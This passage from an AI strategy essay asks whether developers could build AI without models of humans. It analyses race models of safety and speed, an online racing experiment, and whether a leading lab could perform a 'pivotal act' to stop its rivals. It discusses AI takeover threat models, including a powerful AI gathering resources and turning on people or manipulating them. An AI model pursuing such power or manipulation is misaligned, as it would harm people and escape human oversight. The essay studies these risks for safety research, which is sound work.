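But the "zero" in the title refers only to this last stage of training. Zhao and colleagues started from existing language models, mainly from the Qwen family, which had already learned from a huge amount of human text. Larger starting models also gained more. A model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) gained 5.7 points, one with 7 billion gained 10.2, and one with 14 billion gained 13.2. A developer that used this method would keep up with rivals fairly well without human-made tasks or feedback, but its AI would still have been trained on human text from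 the web.

Some much smaller systems use no web data. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters that learned only from ARC-AGI puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip. Cognizant reports that the model solved about 76% of the puzzles in the first version of the test but about 17% in the harder second version. A group of eight such models reached about 22% on the second version, still below the strongest general models.

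Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, come closer to what Garrabrant had in mind. Their program, AlexNot, has no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain the examples, using hand-built pattern detectors based on what cognitive scientists know about human perception and reasoning. AlexNot solved 13.33% of a public set of puzzles from the second version of the test, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle, and a person can read every step of its reasoning. A related program rediscovered equations from physics and biology in sparse, noisy data. The pattern detectors draw on human cognition but contain nothing about what anyone approves of, so AlexNot shows that a developer can borrow from people in the way Garrabrant suggested, though grid puzzles are very different from scientific research.

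The most ambitious attempt is Ineffable Intelligence, the company Silver founded after leaving DeepMind. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation and has since hired several of Silver's former colleagues. Huang and Lin say it will use no pretraining and no human data, so the AI must discover everything from its own experience. Neither article describes a working system.

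Silver avoids human data for reasons of capability, not safety. He told *WIRED*, as Folha de Pernambuco reports, that human data are like a fossil fuel that has provided an incredible shortcut, whereas a system that learns for itself could go on learning forever. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* describes a paper in which he and the computer scientist Richard Sutton predict that AI will eventually learn far more from experience than it now learns from human data. If they are right, a developer that does without human data will be at a disadvantage only temporarily, and will eventually have an advantage.

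That would not make the handicap of doing without human *models* temporary. Silver hopes that his AI will discover new forms of government and economics as well as science, which it could hardly do without learning how people behave. Kumar and Garrabrant were worried about what an AI knows, regardless of how it learned it. An AI that worked out human psychology from its own observations might manipulate people just as well as one that read about it.

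Sutton has started a similar project, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises their view that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an AI has to keep updating its knowledge. For a restrained developer, training an AI inside a simulated world is one of the easiest ways to keep people out of its experience. If Sutton and Javed are right, such an AI will fall behind one that learns in the real world, where it is bound to meet people.

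### Is it the data or the people?

The success of general language models shows that human data make training much easier, but not that the benefit comes from modelling people. The web contains textbooks, proofs and working code as well as gossip and advertising. A model that is good at mathematics may owe nearly all of its skill to the technical material, since predicting what will flatter a human examiner doesn't help when a computer checks the proof.

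One result in *Absolute Zero* fits this explanation. Zhao and colleagues compared two starting models of the same size, one of which specialised in code. The code model began 3.6 points behind the ordinary one in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. The researchers suggest that skill at coding may have strengthened its reasoning. This is only one comparison, and both models had been trained on plenty of ordinary text, but greater familiarity with code seems to have helped more than whatever else the ordinary model had learned.

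A direct test would compare two models of the same size, one trained on the whole web and the other on an equal amount of mathematics, code and science. The developer would then train both on the same problems, with answers checked automatically. If the technical model proved as many theorems, the lack of information about people would not have held it back. None of these projects ran that comparison, and a developer that tried it would struggle to be sure that its filter had removed everything about people.

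The technical model would still learn something about people, because a written proof also records how a mathematician thinks, including which approach the author tried first and which steps seemed to need explaining. Kumar and Garrabrant count a system that imitates human thinking as having a human model, so on a strict reading of their proposal even a library of proofs is suspect. But proofs contain much less about how to frighten or flatter someone than novels and political speeches do.

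How far behind a developer falls depends heavily on how strictly it applies the restriction. If it allows no human writing at all, it gives up almost everything general AI can now do and has to hope that a project like Silver's succeeds. If it allows technical writing, it may stay fairly close to its rivals in mathematics and science, but its AI will know more about people than a strict version of the proposal would permit. Nobody has yet measured either gap in months or years.

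### Where the handicap would be small

The restriction should set a developer back least on tasks where success can be checked by a machine or a measurement and doesn't depend on predicting people. Besides predicting protein structures and forecasting the weather, these tasks include searching for new battery materials, laying out computer chips, and proving that software is free of certain errors. A company in one of these markets could use an AI without human models and leave the remaining judgements to its staff. For instance, the AI could propose drug molecules that bind to a particular protein, and doctors could decide which side effects patients would accept.

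In robotics, the disadvantage depends on the task. Hubinger expected that imitating human language would help with general decision-making but not with fine motor control. A robot that sorts machine parts might therefore lose little without human models, but one that helps an elderly man out of bed might lose more, because it has to notice when he is frightened.

Programming tasks also vary in how much they require modeling humans. If a customer already has a full set of automatic tests, the AI only has to write code that passes them. But most customers have only a rough idea of the app they want, so someone has to work out what they mean.

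Governments have many uses of the first kind, such as breaking codes, simulating nuclear warheads, tracking satellites and finding flaws in software, none of which requires much knowledge of people. The handicap would be severe in diplomacy, propaganda and most military planning, where the result depends on what an opponent decides to do. One agency often needs both kinds of AI. A spy agency could break a foreign ministry's encryption with a system trained only on mathematics, but it would then need human analysts, or a different AI, to work out what the diplomats were planning.

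## Do rivals slow down or speed up when one developer holds back?

If a developer falls behind because it keeps human models out of its AI, its rivals might slow down because they have one fewer competitor to fear, or speed up because the race has become easier to win. Nobody has seen either happen, so the evidence comes from mathematical models of AI races and one online experiment in which volunteers raced for money. All of it concerns developers that slow down or take more care, so applying it to a developer that limits what its AI knows is an extrapolation.

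### Why the wish to finish first erodes safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave the first formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the rules in a few lines. Each team has a capability, meaning how fast it could work without any precautions, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so

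$$\text{score} = \text{capability} - \text{safety}$$

The team with the highest score wins, and its level of safety is the probability that the world avoids a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and $1 - e$ to each of the other teams, where $e$ is called enmity. Enmity is 0 for a team that doesn't mind losing and 1 for a team that minds losing as much as a disaster.

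Suppose the leader is ahead by $\Delta$ in capability and chooses safety $s$. The second team can still win, but only with a level of safety just below $s - \Delta$, which is then also its expected payoff. If it accepts defeat, it gets $(1 - e)s$. Overtaking therefore pays when

$$s - \Delta > (1 - e)s, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

So competition limits the leader's safety level to $\Delta / e$. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, that is 0.25. The leader wins, but with a 75% chance of disaster. Without rivals, it would have built a perfectly safe AI.

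More teams or more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. *Racing to the Precipice* also reports, as a surprising result, that the danger can rise when teams know more about one another's progress.

In this model the leader picks whatever level of safety suits it, but the same payoffs also show what would happen if it committed to more. If it commits to a safety level of 0.4, the second team wins with a level just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 75% to 80%. But if the leader commits to full safety, the second team no longer has to hurry and can win with a level just under 0.8, so the chance of disaster falls to about 20%.

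That good result depends on the second team having no close rival behind it. If a third team trails it by only 0.05, the leader's restraint leaves the race to two almost level teams. The second team can then maintain a safety level of only 0.05/0.8, or about 0.06, and the chance of disaster is 94%.

### Three labs and one prize

In the Armstrong model, the first team to finish wins outright. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 working paper by the economist Li Gan, describes a market in which finishing early helps but doesn't determine the winner.

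The model covers the period from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses top human experts in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. The danger grows with the AI's capability and with the speed of each advance. Safety research reduces it over time. A slower lab therefore reaches each dangerous stage with more safety knowledge, but spends longer there.

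If lab $n$ spends a share $x_n$ of its computing power on capability research, its payoff is

$$U_n = e^{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_m H(x_m)} \times e^{-rT(x_n)} \times (B + \Pi p_n)$$

The first factor is the probability that none of the $N$ labs causes a catastrophe. $H$ is cumulative hazard, the total danger over the whole period, and every lab's hazard counts equally because a catastrophe ruins all of them. The second factor is a penalty of 0.25% a month for arriving $T$ months from the start. In the third factor, $B$ is what every lab keeps if there is no catastrophe, $\Pi$ is a prize for commercial leadership, and $p_n$ is the lab's chance of winning it. Gan assumes three labs and a prize three times $B$.

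The chance of winning depends on the arrival dates:

$$p_n = \frac{e^{-0.075\,T_n}}{\sum_m e^{-0.075\,T_m}}$$

The number 0.075 is the contest's sensitivity to a month's lead. Three labs that arrive together each have a 33% chance. Suppose instead that two arrive in month 18 and the third, slowed by the restriction, arrives in month 30. Only the 12-month gap matters, so the late lab's chance is

$$\frac{e^{-0.9}}{2 + e^{-0.9}} = \frac{0.407}{2.407} \approx 17\%$$

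and each rival's chance rises to 42%. A delay of six months would leave the late lab with 24%, and a delay of two years with 8%.

In this model, labs go too fast because each counts only a third of the hazard its haste adds, and because each can take the prize from the others by arriving sooner. A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if the delay cuts its cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If one rule set the pace for all three labs to maximise their joint payoff, the threshold would be 0.0025, because delaying every lab equally leaves each lab's odds of winning unchanged.

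In the results, racing labs use 50% of their computing power for capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they use 0.06%, finish in 69 months and face a 6% risk.

Gan then lets one lab slow down alone and works out how the other two would respond.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do | Part of the possible gain achieved |
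|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | none |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

The rivals do slow down, but this accounts for only a small part of the improvement. If they had kept research at 50%, the hazards in the formula would add up to a 61% risk, so about 14 of the 18 points come from the restrained lab's own lower hazard and about four from its rivals' response. Cutting research from 50% to 35% delays the rivals by only about two months, because computing power keeps growing. The restrained lab arrives four years after them and has about a 1% chance of the prize.

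### When rivals speed up instead

The rivals could have sped up instead. When one of three labs drops back, the contest becomes closer to a two-lab race, where a month's lead is worth more. Such a lead adds about 1.9 percentage points to a lab's chance of winning when two labs are level, compared with about 1.7 when three are. But each rival also expects to win more often, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe.

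With Gan's prize, the fear of losing everything is slightly stronger, so the two remaining labs slow down a little when the third drops out. A month's lead raises a lab's expected winnings by 2.5% when three labs are level and by 2.25% after the third has dropped out. If the prize were worth only half of $B$, the figures would be 0.71% and 0.75%, and the two labs would speed up.

For a small step back from a level start, rivals slow down if

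$$\frac{\Pi}{B} > N(N-2)$$

and speed up if the prize is smaller than that. With two labs, the remaining one always slows. With three, the prize has to be more than three times what every lab keeps anyway, with four more than eight times, and with five more than fifteen times. Gan's baseline lies exactly on the boundary for three labs, so a very small step back has no effect on the rivals at all. Nobody knows how large the prize for leadership in AI will be compared with what the runners-up keep. An industry with many strong developers is more likely to be one in which rivals react to restraint by hurrying.

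The figures depend heavily on the assumed risk. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan recalibrates the model to a 25% risk, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, so the possible gain shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The paper doesn't model one lab holding back at this lower risk level, but the same formula gives a risk of about 18.5% if one lab adopts the common-rule pace and its rivals change nothing. That reduction would be about 31% of the possible gain.

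Gan set the contest sensitivity at 0.075, without measuring it, so that the model's labs would choose the 50% research share that the calibration assumes. No contest sensitivity produces that share if the risk is below about 11.8%. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were between 5% and 10%, though those researchers were not asked to assume a race at full speed.

Each lab must also pick one research share and keep it for the whole period, so it cannot slow down, watch its rivals and then change its mind. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and takes responsibility for having checked the output. The direction of the results is more useful than the exact percentages.

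### When two firms can slow down together

Rivals that can watch each other have more ways to respond. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any moment, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. The firms are safe while the more capable firm's AI stays at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any time.

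In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate $\beta$ with its rival's. They compare two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, a leader that isn't too far above the safety threshold waits for its rival to catch up, and the two then advance together no faster than safety does. A pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm could do better by departing from it alone. Whether each pattern is an equilibrium depends on how dangerous racing is, which they summarise in a single number called the effective hazard.

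| Effective hazard | Equilibrium | With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $g = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Pacing only | Above 1 |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that both firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is smaller than this, racing is worth the danger even to two firms that trust each other completely. The upper limit is the growth that one firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is larger than this, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

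In the middle region, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring this about alone. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a leader that slows to the safe speed and lets its rival catch up, but the rival keeps racing. The leader then earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. Even this small loss is enough to make a profit-maximising firm race.

A restrained developer in that position couldn't easily tell which kind of rival it had, because under both patterns a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up. A cooperative rival slows down only after it has caught up.

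Faster progress in safety favours pacing over racing. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.45 whenever capability exceeds the threshold. If safety advances at $g = 0.5$, the limits are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race. If it advances at 0.8, the limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and only pacing, of the two patterns, can be sustained. A higher hazard also favours pacing, since the firms have more to fear. Patience does too if the danger grows as capability pulls further ahead of safety, because the worst of the danger comes later and impatient firms care less about it. Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, since a firm can build a lead before its rival notices.

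In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on the more capable of the two systems, so a follower that holds back doesn't reduce the danger directly, whereas in Gan's model every lab adds to the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that a follower's restraint can even backfire, because the leader has less reason to wait for a rival that is slow to catch up.

### Volunteers in a race

People may not behave like the firms in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up volunteers from an online recruitment platform and told them they represented two companies in a race for technological supremacy. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid slightly more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and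 then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a personal setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

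A single Unsafe choice could be very profitable. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize with only a 6.7% chance of a setback, and can expect about 103 units.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players in 172 pairs. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% when it was 60% or 90%. The data did not support two predictions Fernández Domingos and Han had made in advance: that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe.

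The clearest pattern to emerge from a further search was that players tended to copy their rival's previous choice. Among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round and were roughly level with their rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 83% higher if the rival had just chosen it. That increase would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

The finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. This result is barely statistically significant ($p = 0.048$), and it is not significant ($p = 0.11$) when the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round. The pattern also reverses after a round in which the player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, when players who were ahead were more likely to choose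 Unsafe again.

Copying and catching up are hard to separate in this game, because a player whose rival has just gained half a step will lose the prize unless they also choose Unsafe. The analysis also doesn't prove that one player's choice caused the next. But if developers copy one another as these players seem to have done, a developer that visibly holds back might encourage some restraint in its rivals, and one that cuts corners would encourage them to cut corners too.

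The game differs greatly from the real race because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Players therefore had no reason to fear a rival's recklessness, except that they might lose the prize. In Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, rivals slow down only because they all fear that one rival's recklessness could harm everyone.

### From slower AI to AI that knows less

A lab that cuts its research budget slows down, which gives safety research time to catch up and makes its AI safer. Leaving out human models instead changes what the lab's AI can do to people. This may reduce the hazard from its own AI, delay the lab, or both.

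A restrained lab's delay gives rivals a reason to change speed, because it changes their odds of winning the prize. The lab's lower hazard benefits rivals but gives them no such reason, since in Gan's formula it multiplies everyone's chance of survival by the same factor, however fast the rivals go.

Suppose the restriction removes a fraction $f$ of the lab's own hazard and delays it by $d$ months. At Gan's baseline each lab contributes 0.462 to the total hazard, so if the rivals don't change speed, the restrained lab's payoff is multiplied by

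$$e^{0.462f} \times e^{-0.0025d} \times \frac{1 + 3p(d)}{2}$$

where $p(d)$ is its chance of the prize after the delay. The table applies this to a restriction that removes 80% of the lab's hazard, one that delays it by a year, and one that does both. The 80% and the year are invented, since nobody has measured either effect.

| Effect of leaving out human models | Lab's chance of the prize | Risk of catastrophe | Lab's own payoff |
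|---|---|---|---|
| 80% less hazard, no delay | 33% | 64% | 45% higher |
| Same hazard, 12-month delay | 17% | 75% | 27% lower |
| 80% less hazard, 12-month delay | 17% | 64% | 6% higher |

If the restriction delays the lab by a year, it must remove about two-thirds of the lab's hazard for the lab to break even. When the restriction both delays the lab and reduces its hazard, each rival's payoff rises by about 63%, because the rival is more likely to survive and more likely to win. A lab might therefore hope that another lab adopts the restriction.

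The selfish case for holding back also depends on how large the risk is. If the total risk were 25% and the contest were just as sensitive to delay, the same 80% reduction and one-year delay would leave the lab about 21% worse off.

Even these figures overstate the case for restraint. Gan's payoffs leave out customer revenue earned along the way, and a restrained developer would lose some of that too. The model also adds up each lab's hazard separately, so it leaves out the possibility that one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe.

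The lab might also lose some of the safety benefit by speeding up, since a less dangerous AI gives it less reason to be patient. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive at every lab would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their pace. But they race harder, and the risk falls only to 66%. A developer that trusts its AI because the AI has no human models might hurry in the same way.

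Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that a lower hazard makes racing more likely, because firms slow down only when they are afraid. If both firms left out human models and this made racing half as dangerous, an effective hazard of 0.9 in their example would fall to 0.45. The race would then move from the middle region, where the firms could still slow down together, into the one where only racing is possible, though they might still be safer than before. If Hubinger is right that STEM AI can't help with alignment research, safety would also progress more slowly, which favours racing too.

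The firms in both models agree about how dangerous the race is, but developers that disagree about human models probably also disagree about the danger. A rival may refuse the restriction because it thinks human models are harmless or even make AI safer. Such a rival won't slow down for fear of a danger it doesn't believe in, and it may see a competitor's delay only as a chance to win.

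## Could a developer that is ahead make the restriction work alone?

A developer far enough ahead wouldn't have to worry about how its rivals respond, because it could finish first and then stop them from building anything dangerous. Shah considered this possibility in his 2019 reply to *Thoughts on Human Models*. He thought developers could probably build AI without human models, but that this would help only if nobody built the most useful kinds of AI before someone solved the problems that human models cause.

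He saw two ways this could happen. The first was very strong global coordination. In the second, one developer, or a group with the same aims, would make a sudden leap in capability and use it for a *pivotal act*, a single large intervention that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. Christiano had reached a similar conclusion about the behaviorist genie.

### Before and after a pivotal act

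Shah then asked at what point research on avoiding human models would help such a leader.

After a pivotal act, the leader would have no rivals to fear. It could forbid human models for as long as it liked and take its time over the remaining safety problems. The hardest part, getting someone with good values to build and control very capable AI, would already be over. Research done beforehand might help persuade the leader to follow this plan, but the leader could do most of the technical work later.

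So the research matters mainly before the act, when the leader needs an AI without human models to help carry it out. But stopping every other company and government is largely a political task. Suppose a government plans to shut down every rival data centre at once, using an AI that is superb at finding flaws in software. The AI can't predict whether a nuclear-armed rival would treat the shutdown as an act of war, or whether one of the government's own engineers would warn the newspapers, so people would have to work that out by themselves.

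Shah concluded that the leader would be limited to plans that humans can think up, helped by a few narrow "superpowers" such as a powerful new technology. He thought this would be particularly difficult, though he said he had no strong argument beyond intuition. He also pointed out that the AI's other safety measures would have to be loose enough to allow stopping every rival. A strict penalty on side effects, for instance, would rule this out because the side effect would be enormous.

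When Shah and Garrabrant discussed human models in 2021, members of the audience looked for an example of a plan that might work. Ben Pace suggested that someone who had invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could surely have gained a strategic advantage from them. Shah doubted it, unless the inventor already led a major power. Another participant couldn't see how to take over the world with such a weapon, even by causing massive destruction, and a third objected that whoever took over would still have to make AI safe.

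Garrabrant admitted that he had no good story of how the plan could work under known physics. He imagined a universe in which cracking a particular code gives unlimited computing power. An AI that knew only mathematics could crack the code, and researchers could then simulate a huge number of people working together on hard problems such as alignment. He used the example to argue that nothing about intelligence itself rules the plan out. Whether an AI that knows only science is enough depends on which technologies are possible, and nobody knows that in advance.

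### Is a long shot worth trying?

Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended the idea in a comment on *Thoughts on Human Models*. He argued that the first developers of very capable AI will be short of time and have almost no experience with systems that powerful, so their task should be as easy as possible. They might be able to make an AI safe for engineering work long before they could make one safe for everything. If they could also check that it wasn't thinking about people, they could avoid some of the hardest problems, including deception and manipulation, in their earliest systems. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to specify which subjects an AI may think about.

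This is a good reason for a leader to want the restriction, but a leader with rivals close behind may not have time for a method that takes longer to build.

Garrabrant's defence in 2021 was more modest. His case rested on three claims:

- Developers can build an AI that does advanced scientific work without human models.
- Such an AI is substantially safer than one with human models.
- Such an AI is enough to save the world.

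He gave the second claim a moderate probability and the third a small one, but thought the chance that all three hold was still high enough to deserve a lot of attention. He didn't put numbers on them. With invented probabilities of 40%, 50% and 10%, and assuming that the claims are independent, the chance that all three hold is

$$0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 2\%$$

Shah was slightly more pessimistic about each claim. He would have bet against anyone using scientific knowledge alone to take over the world, and was unsure whether he was 99% confident. But when he compared whole plans, he thought that training AI with human examples and oversight was "many orders of magnitude" more likely to work, and by "many" he meant more than two. If the ordinary approach had a 50% chance of success, the plan without human models would have less than a 0.5% chance.

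They disagreed mainly about the alternative. Garrabrant was pessimistic about every plan he knew of, so he wanted researchers to investigate an unusual one whose risks they understood less well. Shah thought researchers already had a promising approach and should improve it. In an August 2019 interview, he had guessed, very roughly, that there was a 90% chance that advanced AI would not work against humanity and wipe it out, even if people especially concerned about the long-term future did nothing more. Someone with that view has little reason to choose a plan with a 2% chance of working.

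Even Garrabrant's view supports only studying the idea. A company would need much better odds of success to justify risking its lead on it today.

Shah mostly accepted that an AI trained only on science would be safer while it was only somewhat smarter than people, but he found a vastly smarter one much more frightening than one trained with human oversight. If it had goals of its own, it might want more resources, very quickly learn about the people in its way, and turn on them. Bensinger has written that the weakest AI able to do science at a human level couldn't perform a pivotal act, and that he expects much more powerful systems to follow within a few years. The leading developer may therefore need an AI as powerful as the ones that worried Shah to perform a pivotal act.

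### The lead as a budget

A leader that plans a pivotal act has to finish its system before its rivals and still have time to use it. If the lead is $L$ months, the restriction adds $c$ months to development, and the leader needs $u$ months to stop its rivals, the plan works only if

$$c + u < L$$

Suppose a developer would finish a very capable AI in 24 months using human models, and its nearest rival would do the same in 36. If leaving out human models makes the work take 25% longer, the developer finishes in month 30. If it then needs four months to stop the rival, it does so by month 34, two months before the rival would have finished.

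Now suppose the rival would finish in month 27 instead. The lead is only three months, and the same restriction delays the developer by six. The rival finishes three months before the developer, which then has no safe AI to use against the rival. The developer might see this coming in month 20 and put human models back in, but by then it would have used up much of its lead on methods it was about to abandon.

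The developer could also restrict only the last eight months of work. A 25% slowdown would then add two months instead of six, which fits within a three-month lead but leaves only one month for the pivotal act. A greater problem is that an AI already trained on human text contains a lot of knowledge about people, which the developer may be unable to remove. This is one reason to follow Kumar and Garrabrant's advice to decide early, although restricting early causes the longest delay.

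In practice, a developer would have to guess all of these numbers, including how close its rivals are.

### How long leads last

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next longest lead, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that models held it for a median of about seven weeks.

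These figures count each model's lead separately, so a company that replaces its own best model can stay ahead for longer than they show. Globaïa, a site that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of lead between laboratories since GPT-4. If the first lead was GPT-4's, which lasted a year, the leads since then have averaged somewhat under three months. This average is rough because Globaïa's top score doesn't match Epoch's.

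Epoch AI's release dates and scores show the same pattern. Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-5 after 103 days, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overtook Gemini 3 Pro 23 days later. In February and March 2026, the two companies passed each other twice in four weeks. The leads in those two months were one or two points, well within the index's margin of error, so it is more accurate to call the companies level.

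A government that applied the restriction to all its developers would care less about these changes than about how far behind foreign developers were. It would also have to consider open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of how far these trail the best closed models, and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has estimated the gap in cyber skills.

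| Who is behind | Gap | Period or date of estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, behind American ones | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, general ability | About 3 months | October 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, general ability | 4 months | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 | AISI |
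| Open-weight models, spatial reasoning | About 7 months | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |

The most recent gaps are longer than the earlier general ones, but they come from tests of particular skills, so they don't show that open-weight models are falling further behind overall. AISI found that the gap in cyber skills had previously been 6 to 10 months and had since narrowed.

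The true gaps may be larger than the table suggests. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, so a four-month gap could really be nearly eight months. Some of the outside companies that run open-weight models for private tests run them badly, which may explain part of the difference.

Companies also withhold their best models from the public for a while. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before its public release. Tech Jack Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means* reports Epoch's caution that unreleased models make the gap between closed and open models look smaller than it is. One company's lead over another is also harder to estimate, because its rivals have unreleased models too. A company that appears to be three months ahead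 could be six months ahead or slightly behind.

In the first invented case above, the restriction and the pivotal act together took 10 months. GPT-4 led for a year, which would have been long enough, but no single model since then has led for 10 months. If the American government restricted all its developers, it would have an average lead of about seven months over China, which is still too short. And if Bensinger is right that a pivotal act requires AI a few years beyond the first human-level scientist, the leader would need a longer lead than any of these.

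This is why Shah's scenario requires a sudden leap. Epoch AI puts the open-weight gap in early 2026 at eight points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A lead of that size wouldn't let anyone stop the rest of the world from building AI. A lead of a few months might matter far more if AI began to improve itself very quickly, but a developer handicapped by the restriction is less likely to reach that point first.

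### When rivals get the technology

The examples so far assume that the leader's work doesn't help its rivals. Hubinger worried that STEM AI's discoveries could make powerful AI easier to build but no easier to align. Better chips or faster ways to train neural networks, for example, would be just as useful to a rival that builds AI with human models.

A rival could get the leader's technology even if the leader were careful. The leader might sell the chips to pay for its research, a former employee might take the designs to a competitor, or a rival might work out the idea from a product.

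In the earlier example, the restriction cuts the developer's 12-month lead to six months, so the developer will finish in month 30 and its rival in month 36. If the developer's AI designs a chip in month 12 that doubles the speed of all further development, and the rival soon gets hold of it, the developer's remaining 18 months of work shrink to nine and the rival's 24 shrink to 12. The developer then finishes in month 21 and the rival in month 24, which leaves a lead of three months. If a pivotal act still takes four months, because factories and governments don't speed up along with the chips, a plan that would have worked with the six-month lead fails.

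Theft of the AI itself could be worse than theft of its inventions. A rival that copied a very capable scientific AI could continue training it on human text, and so get the leader's scientific progress without its restraint. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger argues that humanity will probably not survive if AI capable of advanced science spreads widely. He says that a capable enough AI has reason to gather power and resources for almost any goal, and that people are both a possible threat to it and made of useful matter. His argument doesn't depend on whether the AI was trained on human data, so it would apply even if the rival left the stolen AI unchanged.

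Hubinger suggested that the developer could concentrate on technology that might help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). He was unsure whether this was possible or would help much. Emulation would also create a very complete human model. He also thought that the wealth and power from scientific discoveries might give a developer a decisive advantage, which it could use to invest heavily in aligning more useful kinds of AI, but this would again require a long lead.

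Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes a broader version of the same idea, in which an international project would speed up the helpful uses of AI ahead of the risky ones. A restrained developer could likewise use its AI for vaccines and secure software, but not for chip design or machine learning. It would lose little if rivals copied a vaccine. Shah instead recommended steering AI towards physics and engineering over sales and marketing. Hubinger worries that engineering includes building better AI.

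Even defensive work can help an attacker. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. A restrained developer that used its AI to repair the world's software would therefore have to get the repairs to users very quickly, or keep them secret until it could.

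### Acting for everyone

Even if a leading developer could perform a pivotal act, many people would object. Nobody elected the executives of an AI company to decide what other countries may build. An act strong enough to stop every rival would also be strong enough to keep the people who carried it out in power, and nobody could remove them if they turned out to be corrupt or wrong. A government that expected to be the target might try to strike first.

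Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends almost the opposite of a pivotal act. It calls for many parties, within and across countries, to keep access to frontier AI, and for the politicians and chief executives with the most power over it to be competent and accountable.

Leaving out human models makes the objection stronger in one respect. An AI that understands what people value might at least recognise a cruel order and refuse it, but one that knows only engineering can distinguish a prison from a hospital only by its layout. Its owner therefore has to supply all the moral judgement. Kumar and Garrabrant made the related point that giving everyone, or a few people, a superintelligent system that doesn't encode their values would not obviously lead to a future in which those values are realised.

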